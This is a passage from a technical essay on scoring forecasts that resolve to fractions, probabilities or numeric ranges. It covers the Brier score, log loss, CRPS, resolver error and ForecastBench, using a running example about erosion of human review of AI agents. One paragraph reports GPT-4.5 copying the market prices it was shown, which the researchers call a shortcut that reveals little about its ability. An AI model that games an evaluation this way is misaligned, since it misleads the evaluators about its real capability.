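over all the possible degrees. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this sum is

m·S(p, 1) + (1 − m)·S(p, 0).

Someone who thought the probability of yes was m would have the same expected score on an ordinary yes-or-no question. A proper scoring rule gives that person the best expected score for reporting m, so our forecaster also does best by reporting m.

The Brier score needs no special treatment, because the formula (p − x)² already accepts fractions. It differs slightly from the extended version, which works out as

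x(1 − p)² + (1 − x)p² = (p − x)² + x(1 − x).

The last term doesn't contain p, so the same report is best under both versions. Under the simple version, B expects a score of 0.0925 for reporting 0.35. Reporting 0.1, the outcome B thinks most likely, would raise the expected score to 0.155.

Some scoring formulas that work for yes-or-no outcomes fail for fractional ones. For example, a platform might replace log loss with −ln(1 − |p − x|), which depends on the distance between the forecast and the answer. This equals log loss when x is 0 or 1, and an exact forecast always scores 0. But it isn't proper for the expected degree, so B would get the best expected score by reporting about 0.39, and forecasters with other beliefs would have reasons to shade their answers by other amounts. Readers couldn't undo the shading without knowing what each forecaster believed.

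### Settling a fraction by lot

Platforms that can resolve questions only as yes or no can still give forecasters the same incentive by resolving the question at random, with the probability of yes equal to the degree. In the review example, the auditors would find that x is 0.35, and a computer would pick a random number between 0 and 1. The question would resolve yes if the number was below 0.35 and no otherwise.

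A forecaster's Brier score is (1 − p)² if the draw produces a yes and p² if it produces a no. Its average over many possible draws is therefore

x(1 − p)² + (1 − x)p² = (p − x)² + x(1 − x),

the same expression as before. The forecaster can't affect the last term, so the best report is again the expected degree. The same reasoning works for any proper rule, because the average over the draw is the definition of the extended score.

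The draw in effect picks a binary threshold at random after the forecasts are in. If the computer picks 0.2, the question resolves yes because erosion exceeded 0.2, and if it picks 0.5, it resolves no. Because the threshold is random, nobody has to defend a particular cutoff and forecasters can't focus on one.

The drawback of a random draw is that it adds noise to the scores. Suppose one person forecasts 0.35 and another forecasts 0.55, and the degree turns out to be 0.35. With a fractional resolution, their Brier scores are 0 and 0.04, so the better forecaster always gets the better score. With a random draw, the worse forecaster gets the better score 35% of the time. It would take about 90 such questions, with independent draws, for the gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error. Forecasters might also resent losing because of a random draw, even a fair one. A platform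 that can record the fraction should therefore do so.

### Comparing forecasters who answer different questions

The term x(1 − x) doesn't change what people should report, but it matters a great deal when a platform ranks them. If the review example resolves at exactly 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 gets a perfect Brier score of 0, but a log loss of 0.693, the lowest possible for that resolution. Even the worst possible forecasts, 0 and 1, get a Brier score of only 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question.

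The next table compares four forecasters who each answer many questions. The skilled one says 80% on yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Log loss minus its unavoidable part | Log loss saved compared with answering 0.5 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, on yes-or-no questions | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
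| Always says 50%, on yes-or-no questions | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always says 0.5, on questions that resolve at 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always says 0.35, on questions that resolve at 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 |

Under the Brier score, someone who answers 0.5 to everything looks much better than the skilled forecaster if they choose questions whose answers fall in the middle. This would be easy to exploit on a leaderboard. Log loss has the opposite fault. The person in the bottom row is exactly right every time and still ranks below the skilled forecaster, who is wrong on a fifth of the questions. The extended Brier score wouldn't fix this, since it would give the exact forecaster a worse score (0.23) than the skilled one (0.16).

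One remedy is to subtract the part of the log loss that even an exact forecast can't avoid, which is

−x·ln(x) − (1 − x)·ln(1 − x).

It is 0.693 when x is 0.5, 0.647 when x is 0.35, and 0 when the answer is yes or no. The subtraction keeps the rule proper and gives every exact forecast a score of 0. But it recreates the problem with the Brier score. As the fourth column shows, the person who always says 0.5 now gets 0.05 on the graded questions and beats the skilled forecaster again.

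Scoring people against a reference forecast works better. The platform calculates what a standard forecast would have scored on the question and subtracts the forecaster's score from it. The unavoidable part appears in both scores, so it cancels. With 0.5 as the reference, anyone who answers 0.5 gets exactly 0 on every kind of question, so forecasters no longer gain just by choosing easy ones.

This doesn't make the scores fully comparable either. The exact forecaster in the bottom row improves on a forecast of 0.5 by only 0.05, because 0.5 was already close to 0.35. Forecasters who want to rank higher would now have a reason to avoid graded questions, which is bad for a platform that wants forecasts of gradual harms.

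Many harms start near the bottom of their scale, so a forecaster could beat a reference of 0.5 just by knowing this. The degree on the day the question opens might be a better reference. If that is 0.2, a forecaster who answers 0.2 gets no credit for assuming that nothing will change. Whatever the reference is, the forecaster shouldn't be able to influence it, or the scoring rule may stop being proper.

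The cleanest comparison is between people who answered the same questions at the same time, because the unavoidable part of the score and the room for improvement are then the same for everyone.

### Calibration with fractional answers

A calibration plot shows how well a forecaster's numbers match the outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, the platform groups similar forecasts, such as those near 35%, and plots the share of those questions that resolved yes. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. For fractional questions, the platform plots the average resolution instead. A point on the diagonal at 0.35 means that the harms forecast at about 0.35 went, on average, 35% of the way up the scale from 0 to 1.

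Because each point is an average, twenty questions that all resolved at 0.35 produce the same point as seven that resolved at 1 and thirteen that resolved at 0. Also plotting the individual resolutions as dots would let readers see the difference.

Graded questions also need different error bars. With twenty yes-or-no questions and a true rate of 35%, the standard error of the average is about 0.11. With twenty graded questions whose degrees vary as B expects, it is about 0.07. Suppose a forecaster's answers near 0.35 resolve to 0.5 on average. With the larger standard error, the miss is 1.4 standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. With the smaller one, it is 2.2, and the forecaster probably has a real tendency to underestimate. A platform that used its yes-or-no formula for graded questions would attribute too many mistakes to chance.

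A forecaster could also miss by misreading the question. B might think the review example is about whether erosion will reach 0.5, and give that a probability of 0.2. If B's beliefs are accurate, resolutions on such questions will average 0.35, and B's point will be well above the diagonal. The plot alone doesn't show whether the cause is this confusion or ordinary optimism, so it helps to ask forecasters occasionally what they think their number means.

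### The same forecast from different beliefs

Only the expected degree, m, appears in the proof's final expression, so forecasters have no reason under this format to reveal anything else they believe. A and B both report 0.35, so they get the same score whatever happens. If the degree turns out to be 0.9, each gets a Brier score of 0.30, even though B gave that outcome a one-in-five chance and A ruled it out.

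This can affect decisions. Suppose a government could keep a reserve of human reviewers for $10 million, and the reserve would prevent $100 million of damage if erosion reached 0.5 but would be useless otherwise. The reserve is a waste of money if A is right, but if B is right it saves $20 million on average, well worth its cost. An official who sees only a forecast of 0.35 can't tell that A and B disagree, let alone which of them to listen to.

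The expected degree is enough when damage is proportional to x, because A and B then have the same expected damage. If damage grows with the square of x, and complete loss of review counts as 1, the expected damage is 0.12 under A and 0.215 under B. The question writer could redefine the scale so that x is proportional to the damage, and the forecasts would then differ between A and B. But this requires agreement on how fast the damage grows, and people who use the forecast for different decisions may need different damage curves.

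Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest recovering some of the missing information by adding a contract that pays according to the square of the outcome. A would value a contract paying x² dollars at about $0.12, and B would value it at $0.215. The standard deviation is the square root of the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is 0 for A and √(0.215 − 0.35²) = 0.30 for B. The prices of the two contracts would therefore show that B is far less certain than A, but not that B is worried about a one-in-five chance of near-total loss. Forecasters would have to give probabilities over the whole range of outcomes to show that.

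### Belief as expected truth

Philosophers have debated a similar way of combining degrees with probabilities for vague statements. "Human review has collapsed" is clearly false if people check everything and clearly true if they check nothing, but it is hard to call it either in the cases between. Nicholas J. J. Smith holds that truth comes in degrees, so in those cases the statement can be partly true.

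In 2010 Smith proposed that a person's degree of belief in a statement is its expected truth value. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, gives the example of Don, who is one of two heights, both borderline tall. Suppose "Don is tall" would be true to degree 0.3 at the shorter height and 0.7 at the taller. On Smith's proposal, if the two heights are equally likely, the degree of belief that Don is tall should be 0.5. If the shorter height has a probability of 0.8, the degree of belief should be (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.38.

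The expected degree is calculated the same way. If "human review has collapsed" is true to degree x, then A and B both believe it to degree 0.35. A proper scoring rule with fractional resolutions rewards people for reporting the expected degree, which Smith equates with belief.

Smith's main argument rests on the fact that a person can't act in two incompatible ways at once. If a dog might be dangerous, both uncertainty about the dog and the vagueness of "dangerous" can affect how a person feels about it, but the person can't back away slowly and run away at the same time. Smith concludes that the two influences must combine into a single strength of belief.

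Betting arguments provide further support. Williams reports that when a bookmaker pays out according to how true a statement is, people are safe from combinations of bets that lose money in every case only if their degrees of belief are expected truth values. Someone who will pay $0.35 for a YES share and $0.75 for a NO share in the review example spends $1.10 on a pair that always pays $1. By a parallel argument about accuracy, there is no reason to keep those two numbers, because changing them to 0.30 and 0.70 would lower the person's total Brier score by 0.005 at every possible value of x. Williams adds that philosophers dispute both arguments even for ordinary probabilities.

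Degrees of truth don't combine like probabilities. Keefe explains that in a typical degree theory, "P and Q" is only as true as the less true of the two. If review has eroded to degree 0.35 and the right to appeal against automated decisions has eroded to degree 0.6, the statement that both have eroded is true to degree 0.35. Settling each part by an independent random draw would make both resolve yes with probability 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, while using one random number for both parts would give 0.35 again. A question about a combination of harms should specify the rule for combining them in advance, because forecasters who agree about both harms could otherwise report different numbers.

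Keefe rejects Smith's account, partly because a single figure doesn't show whether it came from uncertainty or vagueness. She adapts an example from Edgington. A person who wants coffee may have no desire for a drink halfway between coffee and tea, but might happily accept a cup that has a 50% chance of being proper coffee. Both cups could get a figure of 0.5, so the figure doesn't predict whether the person will accept a given cup.

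*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) makes the related objection that two rational people with identical preferences and the same combined degree of belief can make different decisions. In the example of the reserve of human reviewers, A's 0.35 comes entirely from partial erosion and B's comes partly from uncertainty, so only B has a good reason to pay for the reserve. This seems a convincing reason not to treat the combined figure as a full description of anyone's beliefs. The figure is still useful, because it gives the degree of erosion to expect on average.

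Keefe also objects that Smith's formula doesn't allow for differences in judgment. Two people can know a man's exact height and still differ in how readily they call him tall. The formula gives both the same degree of belief, because it uses the real degree of truth and not each person's estimate of it. This is less of a problem for a forecasting question with a measured scale. The rules stipulate that 65% review means 0.35, and a forecaster who feels that 0.6 is closer to the truth should still forecast the scale as written. But if a resolver has to choose the degree by judgment, forecasters must also predict how strict the resolver will be.

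Smith thinks it is irrational to place an ordinary bet on a vague statement, because nobody could settle it. Keefe calls the alternative, a bet with partial winnings, unworkable in practice for much the same reason. Manifold's percentage rule shows that partial payouts are easy to arrange, since the market's creator picks a number and the site divides the money. Agreeing on the number is harder. Under its early rules, Manifold did not enforce correct resolutions and advised traders to avoid markets whose creators they distrusted. Keefe's objection is weak where auditors can count approvals, as in the review example. It is much stronger where the question is simply whether review has "collapsed", since two honest resolvers with the same facts could choose 0.35 and 0.6.

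## Resolving to a probability when the facts stay unclear

Sometimes a question has a definite answer, but too little evidence survives to determine it. Suppose a platform turns the review example into a yes-or-no question about whether erosion will reach 0.5 by the end of 2028. The auditors again draw 2,000 consequential actions. They find evidence of a human decision for 850 of them and evidence that nobody looked at 750, but the companies have lost the records for the other 400. The answer is yes if at least 1,000 of the actions went unreviewed. The true number is between 750 and 1,150, so the auditors can't tell whether erosion reached the threshold.

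The audit rule described earlier avoids the problem by counting every action without evidence of review as unreviewed, which brings the count to 1,150 and resolves the question yes. That is easy to apply, but it treats a company whose records burned the same as one that had stopped reviewing. With probabilistic resolution, if the auditors think there is a 60% chance that at least 250 of the 400 missing actions went unreviewed, the question resolves at 0.6 instead.

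### Strict rules and outside judges

Question writers can try to prevent unclear outcomes by naming one source and accepting whatever it shows. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked how many COVID-19 cases and deaths would be "reported/estimated" by the end of March 2021, without making clear whether reported or estimated totals would count. Because testing was limited, the reported totals fell far below the estimates, and forecasters spent part of their discussion on which total the resolver would use.

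The drawback of a strict rule is that a technicality can decide the question. Forecasters in an earlier Good Judgment tournament had to predict whether China would have a violent confrontation with a neighbor in the South China Sea, and the question's resolution depended on whether anyone died. The deciding incident was a Chinese fisherman's stabbing of a South Korean coast guard officer. Readers who wanted to know whether China was becoming more aggressive learned very little from the result.

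GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* allows staff of Good Judgment's public site to refer a doubtful outcome to outside experts or declare the question void. Experts may know more than the staff, but they would still lack the 400 missing records, and a platform that made them choose yes or no would not record their uncertainty. The prediction market Augur has let people trade on "invalid" as a separate outcome, which at least produces a forecast of how likely the evidence is to be unclear.

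### The rained-out game

Probabilistic resolution is simple to apply when rain stops a baseball game in the seventh inning. If one team is three runs ahead, a market on the winner could resolve to the share of past games in which a team with that lead at that point won. If the teams are tied, it could resolve to 50%.

Gamblers have long faced the same difficulty when a game stops before anyone has won. This is called the problem of points, and Blaise Pascal worked on it in the 17th century. Suppose two players put up equal stakes, the first to win three rounds takes everything, and they have to stop at 2–1. The leader has an even chance of winning the next round and the game. If the leader loses that round, the players are level and the leader still has an even chance. The leader's total chance is therefore ½ + (½ × ½) = ¾, so a fair split gives the leader three quarters of the money. Giving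 the whole pot to whoever is ahead would pay a player with a 51% chance of winning as much as one with a 99% chance.

The audit is harder to resolve than the baseball game because nobody has thousands of earlier audits with missing records to count, so the resolver has to judge the probability. But the companies' lost records may turn up one day and show whether the auditors' 60% was reasonable, whereas the baseball game has no true result to discover.

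Another proposal is to pay every share at the last traded price instead of using a resolver's probability. If the price already reflects everything traders know, a resolver will struggle to improve on it. This is a good argument when the resolver knows nothing new, but it is much weaker if, for example, trading on a baseball game stopped before the first pitch, since anyone who has watched seven innings can give a better probability than the last price.

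Paying at the last price also changes what the price means. Suppose traders expect a clear yes with a probability of 30%, a clear no with 45% and an unclear outcome with 25%. If P is the price, and unclear outcomes pay P, a fair price satisfies

P = 0.30 + 0.25P.

The solution is P = 0.40, the chance of a yes among the clear outcomes (0.30/0.75). The price doesn't reflect traders' beliefs about what happens in the unclear cases. If trading continues after everyone knows the records are gone, the equation becomes P = P, and any price satisfies it. A platform that uses this rule should therefore take a price from before the loss became known.

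### Five rules for one belief

A third forecaster, C, shares those traders' beliefs about whether erosion will reach 0.5. C also expects the resolver's probability of a yes to average 0.6 when the evidence is unclear. C's best forecast depends on how the platform handles unclear outcomes.

| Rule for unclear outcomes | Calculation | C's best forecast | What the forecast estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
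| Annul the question | 0.30/0.75 | 0.40 | Chance of a yes, provided the evidence is clear |
| Count as no | 0.30 | 0.30 | Chance that the evidence will show that erosion reached 0.5 |
| Count as yes | 0.30 + 0.25 | 0.55 | Chance that the evidence will fail to rule it out |
| Resolve at 0.5 | 0.30 + (0.25 × 0.5) | 0.425 | Midpoint between 0.30 and 0.55 |
| Use the resolver's probability | 0.30 + (0.25 × 0.6) | 0.45 | Chance that erosion reached 0.5, if the resolver judges well |

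An official who takes a precaution whenever the risk exceeds 42% would take it under the last three rules but not the first two, even though C believes the same thing under every rule.

Let s be the share of unclear cases in which erosion reached the threshold. The true probability is then 0.30 + 0.25s. Resolving unclear cases as no gives the right answer only if s is 0, resolving them as yes only if s is 1, and resolving them at 0.5 only if s is 0.5. Annulling them gives the right answer only if s is 0.4, the same share as among the clear cases.

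That seems doubtful for a harm like this, because companies that stop reviewing their agents' actions may also stop keeping good records. If erosion reached the threshold in 80% of the unclear cases, the true probability would be 0.50, but C's best forecast under annulment would still be 0.40. A platform that asked one question per company would annul the questions about the worst-run companies, and its published track record would make the problem look smaller than it is.

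Annulment also deprives forecasters of feedback. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8% of questions. A reader can still learn a good deal from a forecast under annulment if the platform also asks how likely an unclear outcome is. From C's 0.40 and a separate forecast of 25% for an unclear outcome, the reader can work out the chance of a clear yes, 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, and then the upper limit, 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

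Resolving every unclear question to 0.5 requires no judgment, but it ignores the remaining evidence. The question resolves to 0.5 whether auditors are missing 400 records or 4,000, and whether the records they do have support a yes strongly or only slightly.

Probabilistic resolution targets the quantity that most readers want, but C has to predict the resolver's judgment as well as the facts. Under a proper scoring rule, C's best forecast is the resolution C expects, by the same proof as for fractions. The platform could again settle the question by a random draw, this time with a 60% chance of yes. Suppose C thinks that s is 0.8 but still expects the resolver to average 0.6. C then believes that the chance of the harm is 0.50, but C's best forecast remains 0.45. Anyone who quotes that forecast as the chance of the harm is therefore relying on the resolver's judgment as well as C's.

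### When the resolver is wrong

Resolvers make mistakes even when they try to be fair. Let t be the probability that a perfect judge would give on the same evidence, and let the actual resolver report r = t + e, where e is the error. If e averages zero and has no connection with t, the expected Brier score for a forecast p is

E[(p − r)²] = E[(p − t)²] + var(e),

where E means the average over everything the forecaster thinks possible and var(e) is the variance of the error. The last term again doesn't depend on p, so the best forecast stays the same and everyone's expected score gets worse by the same amount. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the amount is 0.04.

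The extended scoring rules from the previous section remove even this penalty. Their scores are linear in r, so upward and downward errors in r cancel on average.

Noise can still give the worse forecaster the better score on a single question. If C forecasts 0.45, another forecaster gives 0.65, and a perfect judge would resolve at 0.5, C should get a Brier score of 0.0025 and the other forecaster 0.0225. If the resolver chooses 0.6 instead, the scores swap. As with a random draw, the platform needs more questions before its rankings mean much.

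Bias is worse because an error that averages b instead of zero moves the best forecast by b. A resolver who overstates every probability by 0.1 would move C's best forecast from 0.45 to 0.55, and a forecaster who ignored the bias would expect a Brier score 0.01 worse than one who adjusted for it. If the resolver overstates only the unclear cases, averaging 0.7 instead of 0.6, C's best forecast rises to 0.475. Experienced forecasters will learn the resolver's habits and adjust, but readers who don't know them will take the adjusted forecasts at face value.

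Errors near the ends of the scale are hard to keep unbiased, since a resolver who ought to say 0 can only err upward. Take a resolver who answers yes or no and gets it wrong with probability ε, whichever answer is correct. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a yes is q should report

q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = q + ε(1 − 2q).

An error rate of 2% raises C's 0.45 only to 0.452. But for a severe harm with a true probability of 2%, it almost doubles the best forecast, to 3.9%, and half of the questions that resolve yes would do so by mistake. Carefully checking every yes is therefore very useful for rare harms.

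Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch estimated how common such errors are. They had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions in autumn 2025 and had other agents look up the answers in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro checked each question, and one running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. A human expert then carefully resolved 100 questions picked at random and found four errors. The system had resolved one question as yes instead of no, one as no instead of yes, and had answered two that it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

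Two wrong verdicts are too few to tell whether the system more often raises false alarms or misses real events. Its tendency to annul too rarely is clearer, since the expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions and the system caught only one of them. Without the tiebreaker, the Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 100, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

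The data were unavailable in all three cases, in one of them because a US government shutdown had halted collection. A resolver should express doubt in such situations, but the agents answered as if they had none. Asking such agents for a probability might not help much if they said 0.95 when the evidence justified 0.6.

The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, about 9% of the total. A platform could resolve a two-to-one vote for yes at 0.67, but that is a reliable probability only if about two-thirds of questions with that vote turn out to be yes. The agents also aren't fully independent, so three matching votes may mostly reflect a shared mistake. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on about 100.

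If a platform knows the error rate, it can correct for it. With S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) as in the previous section, it can score an official yes as

[(1 − ε)·S(p, 1) − ε·S(p, 0)]/(1 − 2ε)

and an official no by the same formula with 1 and 0 swapped inside S. Averaged over the resolver's errors, the result equals the score against the truth, so the forecaster's best report is q again. The price is that scores vary more from question to question, and the correction is only as good as the estimate of ε. An interval as wide as 1.6% to 9.8% leaves it rather rough. Narrowing the interval takes human labor, since the expert in the study needed an average of 13 minutes per question. Checking 1,000 questions at that pace would take more than 200 hours.

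Platforms could test a resolver who gives probabilities by taking cases with known answers, removing the decisive document, and checking whether about 60% of the cases that the resolver puts at 60% are in fact yes. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, because cases that had a decisive document may differ from those that never did.

### Falling back on one person's belief

A question can resolve to one person's credence, meaning how strongly that person believes something. Pfau's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, a question on Manifold, resolves yes if an AI system outperforms the Metaculus community's forecasts before 2026. If that doesn't happen, and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025, it resolves to Pfau's credence that someone could have done it with existing AI.

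Pfau later made the proposition more precise. The revised version is that one engineer, given four months, could fine-tune a pre-2026 AI model and build software around it so that its average Brier score beats the community's over all yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. He also said that he would not trade in the market, which removes the most obvious reason for him to bias his answer.

The fallback gives traders a result even if nobody runs the study, but it also changes the question from whether anyone did something to whether anyone could have. One trader bought NO shares and commented that it could be done in principle, though perhaps not in practice. Under the fallback, that opinion is partly a reason to buy YES, because if no study appears and Pfau agrees with the trader, YES holders get most of the money.

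At one point the market's price was 60%. A trader could have reached that figure by expecting a positive result with a probability of 20%, a negative one with 30%, and no result with 50%, in which case Pfau's credence would average 0.8:

0.20 + (0.50 × 0.8) = 0.60.

Another trader could have put 55% on a positive result, 35% on a negative one and 10% on no result, and expected Pfau's credence to average 0.5 in that last case, which also comes to 0.60. The first trader's figure depends mostly on Pfau's opinion and the second's mostly on events, but a reader can't tell them apart from the price.

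A panel would reduce dependence on a single resolver. If four resolvers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise adds 0.01 to everyone's expected Brier score instead of 0.04. Averaging does not remove a bias that the whole panel shares. In the review example, four auditors from firms that sell AI agents might all be too optimistic about the missing records.

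### Scoring against the crowd while waiting

Some questions stay unclear only because it is too early to know the answer. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems and people, takes some questions from platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, where they may remain open for years. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe scoring forecasts on these open questions by their squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. When a question resolves, a score against the actual outcome replaces this interim score. The justification is that crowd forecasts tend to move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

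In effect, the question resolves to yesterday's crowd forecast, so forecasters do best by predicting what the crowd will say. That prediction matches their honest probability if they expect the crowd to be right on average by the time of scoring, but not if they think the crowd is making a lasting mistake. Suppose the crowd stays at 30% and a forecaster has good reason to say 10%. The forecaster's interim score is 0.04, while someone who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. If the event then doesn't happen, the forecaster's final score is 0.01 and the copier's is 0.09.

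Interim scores are also too favorable. Even if 30% is exactly right, a forecaster who copies it scores 0 in the interim but has an expected score of 0.21 once the question resolves. An average over open and resolved questions therefore favors forecasters with more open ones.

AI models do copy market forecasts they are shown. For one of its leaderboards, ForecastBench gives models the market's current forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. They regard this as a shortcut that reveals little about the model's ability.

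The shortcut works because market prices are hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems, with the prices they had been shown. On questions that had resolved, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. Prices also became more accurate over the ten days before forecasts were due, with their Brier score falling from 0.084 to 0.077.

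This supports using the crowd as a temporary resolver, but the crowd was already nearly sure about half of those questions, with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A question about a slow harm from AI might trade near 40% for years, and the crowd's forecast would then be a much poorer substitute for the answer.

ForecastBench has since changed how it compares forecasters. They answer different questions, and the questions vary widely in difficulty. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in performance to this. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. On the leaderboard where AI systems may use tools, the estimate for a market question is the market's own Brier score, so the adjusted score is

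(p − x)² − (m − x)²,

where m is the market price on the day forecasts were due. This is the reference forecast from the previous section, with the market as the reference. Someone who submits m scores 0, and a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. With a forecast of 10% and a price of 30%, the adjusted score is −0.08 if the event doesn't happen and 0.32 if it does. It averages −0.04 if the forecaster's 10% is right and 0.04 if the market's 30% is.

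The adjustment works poorly with the interim rule. If the crowd forecast replaces x and hasn't moved since forecasts were due, the second term is zero and the first can't be negative, so nobody can beat the crowd until its forecast moves.

It is unclear whether ForecastBench still uses the interim rule. Bastani and colleagues describe the difficulty adjustment but don't say what happens to open questions. Dominus reproduces the superforecasters' published market score using only their 57 resolved market questions, which is weak evidence that open questions no longer count. The analysis includes only resolved questions, so it doesn't test the rule.

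That published score, 75.6 in August 2026, uses a newer scale called the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. They first described the index as a proper scoring rule, but a reader pointed out that for a single forecast it reduces to the unsquared distance between the forecast and the outcome. It therefore rewards exaggeration on a single question, like the rule in the earlier die example. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, acknowledged the error and said that it doesn't affect the rankings.

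Platforms can also give early feedback without relying on a crowd. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), a preliminary leaderboard ranks AI systems only on resolved questions about regularly published data, such as economic statistics. A system appears there once at least 225 of these questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it submits its forecasts. Someone running the review example could likewise audit a smaller sample every quarter and ask for forecasts of each result. Forecasters would then have several measured answers before the final audit at the end of 2028.

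## Forecasting a numeric range

Forecasters A and B both answer 0.35 when they can give only one number, but a numeric-range question lets them report their different beliefs. Each distributes 100% probability across the possible degrees, and the question resolves to the degree the auditors measure. If 800 of the 2,000 sampled actions lack evidence of human review, it resolves to 0.4.

### Curves, bins and quantiles

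Forecasters can state a distribution as a curve whose height shows the relative likelihood of each value, but the available shapes limit what they can express. An early notice, Metaculus' *numerical question updates*, describes standard bell-like curves (logistic distributions) and Metaculus' hope of allowing more than one peak later. B expects 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 and nothing in between, which a curve with a single peak can't represent.

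In the bin format, the question writer divides the range into bins and forecasters give a probability for each. With bins of 0–0.2, 0.2–0.6 and 0.6–1, B answers 50%, 30% and 20%. A reader can't tell whether the 20% B gives the top bin is for values near 0.61 or near 0.99.

With quantiles, the question writer fixes the probabilities and the forecaster supplies the values, by completing sentences such as "there is a 75% chance that the outcome will be ___ or less". For 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, B could write 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, while A would write 0.35 five times. These answers show how bad B thinks the outcome could be, but a reader who drew a smooth line between 0.4 and 0.9 would infer that B considers outcomes around 0.6 possible, when B has ruled them out.

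### Adding up the Brier score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares a whole distribution with a single outcome. If F(z) is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the measured outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. For any one value of z, the squared difference is the Brier score on a yes-or-no question with its threshold at z. The integral adds up these scores over every possible threshold, which is how the statistician Gneiting describes the CRPS in a set of slides. Lower is better.

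B's forecast changes at only three points, so the sum has four parts. The table assumes an outcome of 0.4.

| Thresholds | B's probability that erosion reaches them | Did it? | Brier score | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | Yes | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0% | No | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
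| **Total** | | | | | **0.095** |

The CRPS is a proper scoring rule because the Brier score is. An honest probability gives the best expected score at each threshold, so an honest distribution gives the best expected total.

B's score would also be 0.095 if the outcome were 0.1, and it would be 0.395 if the outcome were 0.9. Before the audit, B therefore expects

(0.5 × 0.095) + (0.3 × 0.095) + (0.2 × 0.395) = 0.155.

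If B instead put all the probability on 0.35, the CRPS would be the distance between 0.35 and the outcome. B's expected score would be (0.5 × 0.25) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.55) = 0.25. No other single number does better, so B gains by reporting the spread B actually believes in.

The gain is only an average. If the outcome is 0.4, A's confident 0.35 scores 0.05 and beats B's 0.095.

The documentation of a software library, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, gives an equivalent formula:

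CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over those draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for B if the outcome is 0.4. The second term measures the forecast's spread and is subtracted from the first. It is 0.155 for B, so the difference is again 0.095. Without the second term, forecasters would do best with a single confident guess. Adding spread they don't believe in doesn't help them, because it raises the first term by more than the second.

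A platform that reports only the average CRPS can miss a consistent bias in one direction. Suppose two forecasters make single-number guesses. One is always 0.05 too low, and the other is 0.05 too low half the time and too high the other half. Both have an average CRPS of 0.05. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) calls the CRPS insensitive to this kind of bias, known as location bias. With a slow harm, readers would want to know if forecasters kept underestimating it, so the platform should also publish how often outcomes land above forecasters' medians.

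### Scoring the height of the curve

Metaculus uses a different rule. The log loss for a yes-or-no question depends on the probability of what happened, but on a continuous scale any exact value, such as 0.40000, has a probability of zero. Metaculus therefore uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the outcome, called the probability density. Metaculus gives the formula as

log score = ln(density at the outcome),

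with higher scores being better. If the range runs from 0 to 1, a flat curve has a height of 1 everywhere and scores 0. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), meteorologists know the same formula, with its sign reversed, as the ignorance score.

The unadjusted formula would give a score of minus infinity to anyone whose curve was zero at the actual outcome. Metaculus prevents this by adding a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve, which makes the worst possible score ln(0.01) = −4.6. It also caps the height at about 35, so nobody can get a very high score with a very narrow spike. A forecaster who is certain of 0.35, like A, must spread the probability over at least 1/35 of the range, roughly from 0.336 to 0.364. Metaculus then converts the result into a Baseline score, on which a flat curve gets 0, the best possible forecast gets +183 and the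 worst gets −230.

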